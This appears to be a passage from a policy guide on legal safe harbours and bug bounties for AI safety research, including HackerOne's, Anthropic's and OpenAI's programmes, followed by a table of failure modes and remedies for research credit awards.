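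In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on a US Justice Department policy, announced four years earlier, of no longer seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. It also gives them limited exemptions from terms that would hinder their research.

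The text does not explicitly promise that the company will keep an account open. It covers only systems that the company owns or controls, and research that people report to the company while the programme is active. A university that tests a hospital's chatbot might therefore have the hospital's permission and still break the terms of the developer whose model it uses.

As of May 2026, Anthropic's public bug bounty covers faults in its code and infrastructure but excludes jailbreaks and harmful replies. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy, but keeps the sole right to decide who has acted in good faith. The AI safe harbour field in HackerOne's entry for the programme is blank, which does not prove that Anthropic refused the safe harbour. The disclosure scheme that Anthropic closed that month also excluded tests of its models (Anthropic, 2026).

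Researchers can report some jailbreaks through separate schemes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any prompt. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty for problems such as an outsider taking control of a user's AI agent, which the researcher must be able to reproduce at least half the time. OpenAI handles jailbreaks in private campaigns instead. In July, OpenAI (2026) made one of these campaigns, on biological risks, a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

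Bounties suit people who want to report a fault and be paid, but are less useful to those who want to publish. According to the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's earlier biology bounty required an application and a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic supports public disclosure under its general bounty but asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it.

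Tests of ordinary consumer apps remain poorly protected. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), on health chatbots, explains that an API study can miss the effects of a user's saved history or of filters that exist only in the app. Yet companies restrict large automated tests through a browser, and researchers have no reliable way to get permission. API credits do not solve this, so the agreement should name the app if the project needs to test it.

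*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under ethical oversight. This seems the simplest option for a funder, who could attach the same two-page addendum to every award. The supplier would still have to sign it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that independent evaluation continues to depend on the goodwill of a few companies.

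### Failures, signs and remedies

Most of the signs in this table have innocent explanations, so the first step is usually to ask the recipient or supplier.

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the award | No requests 60 days after activation | Ask whether the university has approved the work; pause the expiry date or reassign the credits |
| The recipient resells or lends access | Unknown users or locations, or steady traffic that the plan does not explain | Cancel the affected keys, check the named users and recover the value |
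| Credits go into a product | Training hours far above the plan, or client material in a sampled audit | Charge the commercial price for that part and separate the accounts |
| Free access replaces safety work the recipient already paid for | Its paid safety usage falls as its free usage rises | Set a baseline in the agreement and count only the work above it |
| Reports have little behind them | They repeat the proposal and give no test counts or model versions | Compare them with the bill and inspect a random sample |
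| The supplier delays publication | Its review has no end date, or its objections concern the conclusions | Add a deadline and allow publication when it passes |
| The supplier learns of findings too early | Test answers change shortly after a progress report | Send reports to an independent reviewer and keep dated replies |
| A false alarm stops the study | The account closes without a specific reason | Require a written reason, a human appeal and extra time |
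| The group gets an unexpected bill | Charges continue after the credits run out | Make the account stop at zero unless someone authorises more |
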